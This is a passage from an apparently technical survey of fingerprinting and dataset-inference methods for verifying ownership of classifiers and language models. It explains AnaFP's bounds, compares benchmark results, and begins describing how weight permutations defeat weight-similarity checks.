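For each anchor $x$, the owner then uses Carlini and Wagner's method to find $d$, the smallest change to $x$ that alters the protected model's answer. The straight-line length of $d$ is $|d|$. The point $x + d$ lies on the decision boundary, where even a tiny change to the model could switch the answer. AnaFP processes many anchors in parallel to save time.

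In the third step, the owner therefore lengthens the change by a *stretch factor* $\tau$ greater than 1, which gives the test input

$$x^* = x + \tau d$$

Finally, the owner records the protected model's label for $x^*$ and adds the pair to the fingerprint.

In the two-class example, the anchor (3, 2) has a margin of 2 for class A. The nearest point on the boundary is (2, 1), so $d$ is (−1, −1). A stretch factor of 1.2 gives the test input (1.8, 0.8), which the protected model labels B.

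The stretch factor determines how far past the boundary the test input lies. Yang and colleagues derive this condition for it:

$$1 + \frac{2e}{c|d|} \; < \; \tau \; < \; \frac{m}{2L|d|}$$

### The lower limit

The lower limit is meant to make the fingerprint robust to a thief's alterations. Let $e$ be the largest amount by which these alterations change any logit at $x^*$. In the worst case, the new label's logit falls by $e$ and the original label's logit rises by $e$, so the new label's lead shrinks by $2e$. The derived model still gives the new label a higher logit than the original label if the lead in the protected model was greater than $2e$.

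That lead is zero on the boundary and grows as the input moves past it. Let $c$ be its rate of growth at the boundary, which is the length of the logit margin's gradient there. Since $d$ is the shortest way across, it meets the boundary at a right angle, and this is also the direction in which the lead grows fastest. The test input lies $(\tau - 1)|d|$ beyond the boundary, so the lead is approximately

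$$(\tau - 1)\,c\,|d|$$

Setting this greater than $2e$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the lower limit.

The proof assumes that the lead keeps growing at the same rate, which is only approximately true in a real network. It also compares the new label only with the original one, so a third class could overtake the new label in a derived model. An owner can close both gaps by computing the protected model's logits at $x^*$ and checking that the new label leads every other class by more than $2e$.

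### The upper limit

The upper limit is there for uniqueness. Let $m$ be the smallest margin that any independent model has for the original label at the anchor. Let $L$ be the most that any independent model's logit vector changes per unit of distance between the anchor and the test input (a local Lipschitz constant).

The test input is $\tau|d|$ away from the anchor, so no logit changes by more than $L\tau|d|$. At worst, the original label's logit falls by that amount and a rival's rises by the same amount. The remaining margin is at least

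$$m - 2L\tau|d|$$

This is positive whenever $\tau$ is below $m/(2L|d|)$. Every independent model then keeps the original label and so does not match the fingerprint.

This half of the proof is valid, but the upper limit is stricter than necessary. If the whole vector of logits moves by at most $L\tau|d|$, two of its entries cannot both move by the full amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, gives the standard form of this result, which has $\sqrt{2}$ in place of 2. The upper limit could therefore be about 41 percent higher.

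### A worked example

Suppose that $|d| = 0.5$, $c = 8$, $e = 0.5$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$. The limits are

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 0.5}{8 \times 0.5} = 1.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6}{2 \times 3 \times 0.5} = 2.0$$

A stretch factor of 1.6 satisfies both. It puts the test input 0.3 beyond the boundary, where the new label leads by about 2.4. The thief's alterations can reduce this lead by at most 1. The test input is 0.8 away from the anchor, so an independent model's margin for the original label is still at least 6 − 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2.

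Now suppose heavier alterations shift the logits by up to 2.5. The lower limit rises to 1 + 5/4 = 2.25, which is above the upper limit of 2.0. No stretch factor satisfies both conditions, so AnaFP discards the anchor. With $\sqrt{2}$ in the formula, the upper limit would be 2.83 and the owner could keep the anchor.

The upper limit also explains why AnaFP starts from high-margin anchors, since a larger $m$ widens the interval. Yang and colleagues obtained no valid test inputs from CIFAR-10 anchors with margins below 2.5. Margins between 2.5 and 5 produced three test inputs and an AUC of 0.791, while margins of 5 or more produced 57 test inputs and an AUC of 0.958.

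### Estimating the limits from surrogate models

Measuring $e$, $m$ and $L$ over every possible model is impossible, so AnaFP estimates them from two *surrogate pools*, small collections of models that represent the derived and the independent ones. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, the derived pool held six models made by fine-tuning or distilling the protected model. The independent pool held six models, three for each of two architectures, each trained from a different random start.

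Using the smallest margin and the largest $L$ in the pool can leave no valid stretch factor, so AnaFP uses quantiles instead. For example, the 0.1-quantile of a set of margins is the value that about a tenth of them fall below. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the median (the 0.5-quantile) for both $m$ and $L$, and kept the maximum for $e$.

This choice strongly affects the upper limit on the stretch factor. Suppose the six independent models have margins of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 at an anchor, with $L$ and $|d|$ as before. The median margin is 6, which gives an upper limit of 2.0. The smallest margin is 2, which gives an upper limit of 0.67, so no stretch factor above 1 is valid.

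There is also a circularity in the lower limit. It depends on $e$, which the owner measures at the test input, but the test input's position depends on $\tau$. AnaFP deals with this by trying 500 evenly spaced values between 1 and the upper limit. It calculates the lower limit separately for each value, rejects values below their own lower limit, and picks the one that is furthest from the nearer limit:

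$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \, \min\{\tau - \tau_{\text{lower}}(\tau), \; \tau_{\text{upper}} - \tau\}$$

The table shows four such values for the worked example, on the assumption that $e$ grows with distance and equals $0.4\tau$.

| $\tau$ | $e$ | Lower limit | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit (2.0) | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.24 | Below it | 0.80 | Rejected |
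| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.9 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Of these, AnaFP would use 1.7, because it leaves the most room for errors in the estimates. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives. Choosing a valid stretch factor close to either limit lowered the AUC slightly. Setting every stretch factor to one of the limits, without discarding any anchors, lowered it more. Discarding unsuitable anchors therefore seems to matter more than the exact position of the remaining test inputs.

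### How many surrogate models an owner needs

A fingerprint that works on the models in the surrogate pools may fail on others. Lukas and colleagues' test inputs had nearly perfect conferrability scores on the 36 networks used to generate them, but averaged at most 0.49 on other networks.

AnaFP appears to need fewer surrogates. Yang and colleagues varied the size of each pool from two to ten models and found little improvement beyond six. With only fine-tuned models in the derived pool and only the protected model's architecture in the independent pool, the AUC was 0.912. Adding distilled models and a second architecture raised the AUC, but further variety made little difference. For owners on a limited budget, the researchers recommend using the hardest cases, such as distilled models and independent models with the protected model's architecture.

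A likely reason for the difference is that AnaFP uses its pools only to estimate three numbers per anchor, whereas the conferrable-example method adjusts every pixel to suit the pool. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) studied this kind of overfitting in methods that train a scoring function together with the test inputs. An earlier method, MetaV, trains one large scoring network for all the test inputs. LiteGuard trains a small one for each input and enlarges the pools with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. For models that predict properties of molecules, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.944 with five trained models per pool, about the same as MetaV with 30.

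Checkpoints take almost no extra computation to produce, but it matters when they are saved, because very early ones still answer almost at random and those from near the end hardly differ from the finished model. For language models, Yang, Liang and colleagues also found that their method, TOPF, needed only a small set of reference models.

AnaFP took 33 minutes to generate a fingerprint for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using pools of four models. IPGuard took about one minute, and universal perturbations took almost five hours. AnaFP's time does not include training the surrogates. Owners can reduce that training by using public models for the independent pool, and fine-tuning their own model for the derived pool takes little compute.

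### Tests on unfamiliar models

Yang and colleagues tested each fingerprint on 120 derived and 120 independent models, none of which were in the surrogate pools. The derived models were made with six kinds of alteration, 20 models for each. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and PROTEINS (classifying proteins represented as graphs).

The six other methods in the comparison were IPGuard, universal perturbations, ADV-TRA, MarginFinger, AKH (which uses inputs that the protected model misclassifies) and GMFIP (which trains a generator to produce test inputs). The table gives the average AUC over five runs. A dash means the researchers did not apply the method to graphs.

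| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| Universal perturbation | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 | – |
| AKH | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 | – |

AnaFP had the highest AUC on every task. On CIFAR-100, however, the independent model still scored higher than the derived model in about one in nine pairs. Distilled models caused most of the errors on CIFAR-10.

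The size of AnaFP's lead is uncertain. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 in *IrisFP*, again with a ResNet-18 as the protected model and 120 suspects of each kind. ADV-TRA had an AUC of 0.799 in that test and 0.878 in the AnaFP test. This difference is as large as AnaFP's lead over ADV-TRA, even though largely the same researchers ran both tests.

AnaFP again ranked high in a later comparison. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on a classifier of cat and dog breeds, with 50 derived and 50 independent models, and AnaFP had the highest AUC, 0.945. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication.

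### How much of the guarantee remains

Yang and colleagues' theorem states that a test input within the limits is certain to be both robust and unique. To see how the quantiles affect this, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with nine settings, from strict to lenient:

| Quantiles for $m$ / $L$ | Valid test inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
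| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings left no valid test inputs. The theorem is stricter still, because it requires the smallest $m$ and the largest $L$, so applying it literally would have produced an empty fingerprint for this model.

The main result uses the median margin and the median $L$ of the six surrogate independent models. Half of these models have a smaller margin than the median, and half have a larger $L$, so the theorem's assumptions hold for at most three of the six. They may hold for none, since the models with large margins may not be the ones with small $L$. The guarantee therefore does not extend to every model in the pool, or to models outside it.

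The results also leave it unclear how much the limits themselves contribute. The highest AUC came from a setting more lenient than the medians, but more lenient settings also produce more test inputs, and a matching rate based on 11 inputs is much coarser than one based on 103. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare fingerprints of the same size. They describe performance as stable, with an AUC above 0.950 at every setting from the medians onwards, but the AUC they report falls to 0.938 and 0.896 at the most lenient settings.

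Yang and colleagues advise owners to start with strict quantiles and relax them until about 20 to 100 valid test inputs remain. They used different settings for different tasks, including 0.3 and 0.7 for CIFAR-100. The owner therefore chooses the strictness to get a convenient number of inputs rather than to meet a target error rate.

Another weakness in the estimate of $L$ is that AnaFP measures the change in logits only from the anchor to the boundary point, while the theorem requires the change from the anchor to the test input. With a stretch factor of 1.6, more than a third of the path is unmeasured. An owner could fix this by measuring at the test input.

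A value of $L$ that holds for every independent model is much harder to obtain. Brau and colleagues point out that the true constant of an ordinarily trained network is unknown, and that multiplying the constants of its layers, which takes little computation, usually gives a bound that is far too high. A very large $L$ would push AnaFP's upper limit below 1. Engineers can build networks with a known constant, but an owner cannot control how independent developers build theirs.

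AnaFP is therefore better understood as a way to select promising test inputs than as a source of guarantees. An owner with a dozen surrogate models could run each candidate input through them and keep the inputs that produce the right responses, much as Lukas and colleagues did. AnaFP's limits add an estimate of how far a model can differ from the surrogates and still respond correctly to each input. The evidence that this estimate helps comes from the tests on unfamiliar models.

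### Placing inputs where several boundaries meet

In IrisFP, Geng and colleagues try to ease the trade-off by looking for inputs close to the boundaries between all the classes. Near an ordinary boundary between two classes, a classifier might give them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so a small alteration can switch the answer. With ten classes, the owner could instead aim for a probability of 0.4 for the chosen class and about 0.07 for each of the others, which gives the chosen class a clear lead even though its probability is low.

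In IrisFP, the owner adds four slightly altered versions of each input, each with its own expected label, and treats the five as a group. The owner then tests the groups on nine surrogate models derived from the owner's model and nine independent ones, and keeps the groups whose matching rates differ most between the two pools, relative to the variation within each pool.

With a ResNet-18 as the protected model, IrisFP had an AUC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.916 on CIFAR-100, while AnaFP had 0.957 and 0.893 in its own tests. The sets of suspect models differed, so these figures do not show which placement is better.

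## Fingerprints from ordinary inputs, output patterns and training data

Owners can also fingerprint a classifier without searching for points near its decision boundary. They can use ordinary photographs that the protected model misclassifies. They can also compare how a model's outputs for different inputs relate to each other, which works even if a thief has changed the list of classes. With dataset inference, they test whether the suspect model responds differently to their private training data than to other data.

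### Queries, representation and detection

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides every black-box fingerprinting scheme into the choice of queries, a representation of the answers and a detection rule.

An owner can draw the queries, or test inputs, at random from ordinary data, alter inputs as in an adversarial attack, select inputs that the protected model misclassifies, or create many variants of a few images.

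The owner stores a model's answers as a representation $Z$, which can be the raw labels or probabilities, the distance between the answers to each pair of related inputs, or a table of similarities between all the answers.

The detection rule compares $Z_P$, from the protected model, with $Z_S$, from the suspect. It can be a simple distance or a classifier trained to recognise derived models. Either way, the owner needs some independent models to set the threshold.

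IPGuard, for example, combines adversarial queries with raw labels and a matching rate. These parts are interchangeable, so Godinot and colleagues could recombine the parts of four published methods into about 100 new ones. Many of these were worse than the originals, but starting IPGuard's search from misclassified images raised its detection rate by about 10 percentage points on one set of test models.

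### The protected model's own mistakes

Godinot and colleagues also propose a very simple baseline. The owner picks photographs that the protected model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect model gives them the same wrong labels. They named it the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is different. Similarly, accurate classifiers agree when they are right but tend to make different mistakes.

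An unaltered copy always repeats the mistake. For any other model, let $q$ be the chance that it gives a different label from the protected model on a random misclassified input. Let $a_P$ and $a_S$ be the two models' accuracies and $\delta$ the share of all inputs on which they disagree. Then

$$q \geq \frac{\delta - (1 - a_S)}{1 - a_P}$$

When the two models disagree on an input, the protected model is either right or wrong. If it is right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most $1 - a_S$ of all inputs. So the protected model must be wrong in the remaining disagreements, which make up at least $\delta - (1 - a_S)$ of all inputs. Dividing this by the share of inputs the protected model gets wrong gives the bound.

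Suppose the owner's model and the suspect are both 90 percent accurate and disagree on 14 percent of all inputs. On inputs that the owner's model misclassifies, they disagree at least (0.14 − 0.10)/0.10 = 40 percent of the time. If this rate, $q$, is exactly 0.4, the chance that the suspect repeats all ten of ten independently drawn mistakes is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent.

This guarantee covers detection only of exact copies, so an owner who wants to catch altered ones has to require fewer matches, which makes false accusations more likely. The bound is also useless when $\delta$ is no larger than the suspect's error rate, as can happen when two independent models make many of the same mistakes.

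### Comparing outputs with each other

A thief can adapt a stolen classifier to a new task by replacing its final layer and training it on other classes. The copy might then sort images into "indoor" and "outdoor" instead of "cat" and "dog", so its labels can't be meaningfully compared with the protected model's. But two images that produced similar outputs in the protected model may still produce similar outputs in the copy.

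Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, use this idea in a method called sample correlation. The owner sends $n$ inputs to a model, obtains the output vectors $o_1, \ldots, o_n$, and computes the cosine of the angle between every two of them:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_j}{\|o_i\|\,\|o_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The resulting $n \times n$ table, $C$, is the fingerprint. To compare two models, the owner takes the average absolute difference between their tables:

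$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|C^S_{ij} - C^P_{ij}\big|$$

The verdict is "derived" if the distance is at or below a threshold.

In the following invented example, the same three inputs go to a protected model, a derived model that sorts images into two new classes, and an independent model with the original classes.

| | Protected model | Derived model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
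| Output for input 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Output for input 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Output for input 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Similarity of outputs 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Similarity of outputs 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of outputs 2 and 3 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Distance from protected model | 0 | 0.058 | 0.225 |

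If the owner compared positions in the output list, the derived model would match the owner's model on none of the inputs, and the independent model would match it on two. Sample correlation ranks them correctly because the derived model still gives similar outputs for inputs 1 and 2 and a different one for input 3.

Ordinary images are poor inputs for this method too, because competent classifiers group them the same way. One version uses images that both the protected model and several distilled copies misclassify. A faster version needs no extra networks. It creates hard-to-classify images by pasting part of one training image onto another and sometimes flipping the result. Preparing this kind of fingerprint for CIFAR-10 took 4.5 seconds, compared with 456 seconds for IPGuard and over 25,000 seconds for conferrable examples.

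On CIFAR-10, the faster version had an AUC of 1.00 for fine-tuned, pruned and distilled models. For models distilled and then trained on adversarial examples, its AUC was 0.92, while IPGuard and conferrable examples were close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.52. The faster version also detected copies retrained for new classes. With 100 ordinary images, its AUC fell to 0.88 for models distilled from labels and 0.78 for the adversarially trained ones.

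If a service returns only labels, the owner can approximate each output vector by giving the returned label most of the probability and spreading the rest evenly over the other labels. This worked well except for copies that had all their layers retrained for new classes. The AUC for those was 0, meaning that every such copy was further from the protected model than every independent model was. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) later applied the same distance to face recognition.

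Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, had already proposed a simpler comparison that also works across different label sets. Each ordinary input $x_i$ has an adversarially altered partner $x'_i$, and the owner records how far apart a model's two outputs are:

$$v_i = \mathrm{dist}\big(f(x_i), f(x'_i)\big)$$

The list of these distances is the model's decision distance vector. The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the protected model's vector is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), its similarity is 0.99 to a derived model with the vector (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and 0.43 to an independent model with the vector (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The two models can have different numbers of classes, since each distance is between two outputs of the same model.

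The search favours altered inputs that change the protected model's output a lot and produce outputs that differ from one another. Li and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the highest similarity found among reference models that the owner knows to be independent.

The researchers tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of related models and counted a pair as correct if it scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs containing an unrelated model. ModelDiff was correct for 132 pairs, or 91.7 percent. It failed on all 12 models that had been trained on the original's outputs but had a different architecture. It did recognise distilled models when the training had also used the original's internal activations, but a thief with only black-box access cannot see those. ModelDiff also cannot show which of two similar models came first.

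### How much the complicated methods add

Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with their own implementations of several published methods, allowing 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5 percent. The table shows the percentage of derived models that each method detected. Zest, the only method not described above, queries a model with many variants of each image.

| Method | Pruned | Distilled from probabilities | Distilled from labels | Distilled from labels, with adversarial training |
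|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 71 | 46 | 7 | 6 |
| IPGuard | 94 | 64 | 12 | 2 |
| ModelDiff | 94 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| Zest | 86 | 74 | 38 | 29 |
| AKH | 91 | 78 | 46 | 92 |
| Sample correlation | 92 | 81 | 59 | 100 |

Every method, including random photographs, also detected all the exact and fine-tuned copies, so a perfect score on those copies is no evidence that a method is good. The methods differed on distilled copies, where AKH did much better than the two methods that use adversarial inputs. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small alterations of an image, which makes IPGuard's test inputs less effective, but an adversarially trained copy can still repeat the protected model's mistakes on unaltered photographs.

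The last column probably overstates how well AKH and sample correlation work, because its results come entirely from the test models that Guan and colleagues created for sample correlation. In that collection, derived and independent models differ clearly in how often they disagree with the protected model on inputs it misclassifies, but the two groups overlap in the ModelReuse collection, which Li and colleagues created. Guan and colleagues reported perfect separation for models distilled from labels, but sample correlation detected only 59 percent of such models when Godinot and colleagues used both collections.

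The comparison shows that a new method should have to outperform AKH, which needs no gradients or extra networks to generate its test inputs. Boundary methods can still be useful, since one of them, AnaFP, clearly outperformed AKH in Yang and colleagues' later tests.

Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and sample correlation and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400. Zest needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries to reach its reported performance, and a thief could easily notice that many.

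### Dataset inference

Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, so a model is usually more confident about them than about similar new inputs. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) argue in *Dataset Inference* that every stolen model inherits some of this pattern, because even a thief who only distils the protected model learns indirectly from its training data. The owner can therefore test the suspect model for this pattern on that data, as long as the data is private.

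A related technique, membership inference, tests whether a model was trained on one particular example. It is often little better than guessing, because some examples are naturally easier than others. Dataset inference combines many examples, so it needs only a slight average difference between the model's behavior on training examples and on unseen ones.

The owner first measures how far each image lies from the suspect model's decision boundary. With black-box access, the owner uses a procedure called Blind Walk, which adds random noise to the image and keeps moving in the same direction until the label changes or it reaches 50 steps. The distance covered is one margin feature. Ten walks with each of three kinds of noise give 30 features per image and take up to about 300 queries.

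With white-box access, the owner can use gradients to find the shortest distance to each of ten other classes. Measuring each distance in three ways also gives 30 features. Surprisingly, this usually worked less well than random walks. Maini and colleagues suggest that the shortest distance reflects small irregularities in the boundary, whereas random walks measure the typical distance to it.

Next, the owner trains a regression model $g$, a small two-layer network that converts the 30 features into a single score. The network trains on examples from the protected model's responses to private and public images, and learns to give private images low scores and public images high ones.

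Finally, the owner computes these scores from the suspect model's responses to $m$ private and $m$ public images and applies a one-sided t-test. With $\bar{c}$ as the mean score and $v$ as the variance of the scores in each group,

$$t = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{public}} - \bar{c}_{\text{private}}}{\sqrt{(v_{\text{public}} + v_{\text{private}})/m}}$$

The p-value is the chance of a $t$ at least this large if the suspect model treats both groups alike. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", as the test cannot return "independent".

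Suppose the owner uses ten public and ten private images, the mean scores are 0.4 for the public images and −0.6 for the private ones, and both variances are 0.25. Then $t$ is 1.0/0.224, or 4.5, and the p-value is below 0.001. If the private mean is 0.3 instead, $t$ is 0.45 and the p-value is about 0.33, so the test is inconclusive.

Maini and colleagues obtained these results with Blind Walk and ten private images. The p-values are rounded to the nearest power of ten, except those for the independent models.

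| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: difference in means | CIFAR-10: p-value | CIFAR-100: difference in means | CIFAR-100: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.97 | $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84 | $10^{-27}$ | 1.42 | $10^{-10}$ |
| New architecture trained on the private data | 1.40 | $10^{-10}$ | 1.47 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Distilled from probabilities | 1.05 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.18 | $10^{-1}$ |
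| Distilled from labels | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

Ten images were too few to detect distillation on CIFAR-100, but fewer than 50 were enough for most kinds of theft. Using fewer images reveals less of the owner's private data to whoever operates the suspect model.

A thief can also evade the test. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, trained a model on the stolen data with adversarial examples, which changed its distances to the boundary. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by 6 and 13 percentage points.

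### False positives from similar data

Szyller and colleagues' more serious objection is that dataset inference can lead to a false accusation against an honest developer whose data is similar to the owner's. They point out that the independent model in the original experiment had been trained on the public images used in the test. It should therefore be more confident about those images than about the private ones, which makes a false accusation unlikely.

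For a fairer test, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were split at random into two halves. The protected model trained on one half and an independent model on the other. The public images came from CIFAR-10's test set, which neither model had trained on. With ten private images, the difference in means was 1.62 for the protected model and 1.14 for the independent one. The independent model's p-value was about $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-100, it was about 0.01. Revealing more private images strengthened the false accusation against the independent model.

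Szyller and colleagues also offer mathematical arguments. For a simple linear classifier, they calculate the chance of a false accusation as

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the size of the private training set, $k$ is the number of private examples the owner reveals, $D$ is the number of input dimensions that contain only noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 training examples and ten noise dimensions, the chance is 49 percent if the owner reveals ten examples and still 31 percent if the owner reveals 10,000.

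This formula assumes a fixed threshold halfway between the results expected for stolen and independent models, but the actual method uses a t-test, which would usually return "inconclusive" on evidence this weak. A second theorem, for neural networks, shows that two models trained on similar data have similar average margins on the same inputs. But dataset inference compares one model's margins on two groups of inputs, so the theorem does not directly explain the false accusations. The experiment is stronger evidence of them than either theorem.

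The independent model had seen neither group of images, so it should have treated them alike if they came from exactly the same distribution. A slight difference between CIFAR-10's training and test images could explain why it treated them differently, but Szyller and colleagues did not test this.

The problem does not arise with every data set. Maini and colleagues trained a model on a separate collection of house-number photographs, with no images from the owner's training set, and the test was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.31. When they added 30 percent of the owner's images to the model's training data, the p-value fell to 0.008. An owner therefore cannot assume that the nominal error rate of 1 percent holds, and can check it only by running the test on independent models trained on similar data.

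### Attempts at repair

Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to the regression model. Adding some of the independent developer's images to its training data did not prevent the false accusation, with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. Doubling the number of layers to four raised the p-value only to about $10^{-7}$. They consider the problem unsolved, and perhaps unsolvable unless the owner's data come from a clearly unique distribution.

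The same difficulty arises with language models. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) replaces the margin features with 52 statistics that may indicate whether a model saw a text in training. It requires a private comparison set from the same distribution as the suspected training text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains why it is hard to guarantee that the distributions match. An author's unpublished drafts, for example, may differ from the published versions. Other people may also quote or discuss a text once it is published, so a model may predict it better than the drafts even if it never trained on the text itself.

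Even a small mismatch between the suspected and comparison texts can cause false positives. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found many when it took the two sets from blog posts on different topics. A dishonest accuser could also produce false positives on purpose. To reduce the mismatch, the paper proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model so that they resemble the owner's.

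The repair seems to need a lot of data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied it to collections the size of a typical AI benchmark, where it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases. Most errors were misses. A classifier could distinguish the real texts from the synthetic ones by their wording alone, with an AUC above 0.78, so signs of memorisation added little. The difference in wording mostly disappeared when the generator had trained on a nearly complete large collection. For web text from Common Crawl, the AUC fell to 0.55.

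### Shared data and derived models

A positive result from dataset inference is evidence about the suspect's training data, which is a different matter from whether the suspect is a derived model. The two claims can come apart:

| How the suspect model was made | Contains information from the owner's data | Derived from the protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Distilling the protected model | Yes, indirectly | Yes |
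| Stealing the data and training a new model | Yes | No |
| Training on the same public data | Yes | No |
| Training on separate but similar data | No | No |

Maini and colleagues tested dataset inference on networks trained on the same public data, ImageNet. They treated a Wide ResNet as the protected model and tested two other networks, AlexNet and Inception V3. Dataset inference flagged both after ten images. The researchers count this as a success because the networks shared training data. But neither was derived from the Wide ResNet, so an owner who presented the result as proof of a copied model would be wrong.

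An owner using dataset inference as evidence of copying must therefore show that the data were private and that nobody else could have obtained similar data. Szyller and colleagues point out that the second can be difficult to show. Two companies may buy data from the same vendor or collect it independently in the same narrow field. Even with unique data, a positive result cannot show whether the thief took the model or the data set. Testing the suspect model for the protected model's mistakes or decision boundary could help, because a new model trained on stolen data should match the protected model less closely than a copy does.

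## Comparing the weights and activations of language models

Many companies publish the weights of their language models. If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner can compare the two models directly instead of comparing their answers. This avoids the randomness in a language model's outputs, but it can miss a copy, because two models with very different weights may compute exactly the same function. Some statistics also look alike in almost any two models, so comparing them can wrongly flag an unrelated model as a copy.

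### The direction of the weights

The simplest approach is to treat all of a model's weights, listed in a fixed order, as one long vector. The owner can then compare two models with the same architecture by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Ten models derived from LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.995. Four independent models of the same size, including Meta's successor LLaMA-2, had a similarity of at most 0.015.

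The gap is so wide because the vectors have billions of entries. At that size, two vectors of unrelated weights are almost at right angles, since the positive and negative products of their entries cancel out. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the vector's direction hardly changes. Zeng and colleagues also tried to change the direction on purpose, by penalising similarity to LLaMA-7B while fine-tuning a copy. As the similarity fell, the copy's results on eight standard tests soon dropped to the level of random guessing.

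### Different weights, same function

A thief can turn the vector without any training, by rearranging the weights so that the changes cancel out.

A language model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. In the attention part, the model computes a "query" and a "key" for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information the first token takes from the second. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, the attention part computes

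$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW_VW_O$$

Here $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights, and $d$ is the length of a token vector. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately through a row of artificial neurons:

$$\sigma(XW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear one such as ReLU, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants that the model learns.

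The order of the neurons in a feed-forward part doesn't affect its output. Suppose the part has one input, two neurons, one output and no bias terms. The neurons' input weights are 3 and −1, and their output weights are 1 and −2. For an input of 2, the neurons produce ReLU(6) = 6 and ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output is 6. If a thief swaps the neurons together with their weights, the output stays the same for every input. But the list of weights changes from (3, −1, 1, −2) to (−1, 3, −2, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.67. In a real model with thousands of neurons per layer, randomly reordering the neurons brings the similarity between the original and reordered weights close to zero.

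Rotating the queries and keys works in a similar way. Suppose one token's query is (3, 1) and another's key is (2, 1), which gives a dot product of 7. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the dot product is still 1 + 6 = 7. The old and new queries are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. More generally, a thief can choose any invertible matrix $C$ and replace

$$W_Q \rightarrow W_Q C, \qquad W_K \rightarrow W_K (C^{-1})^\top$$

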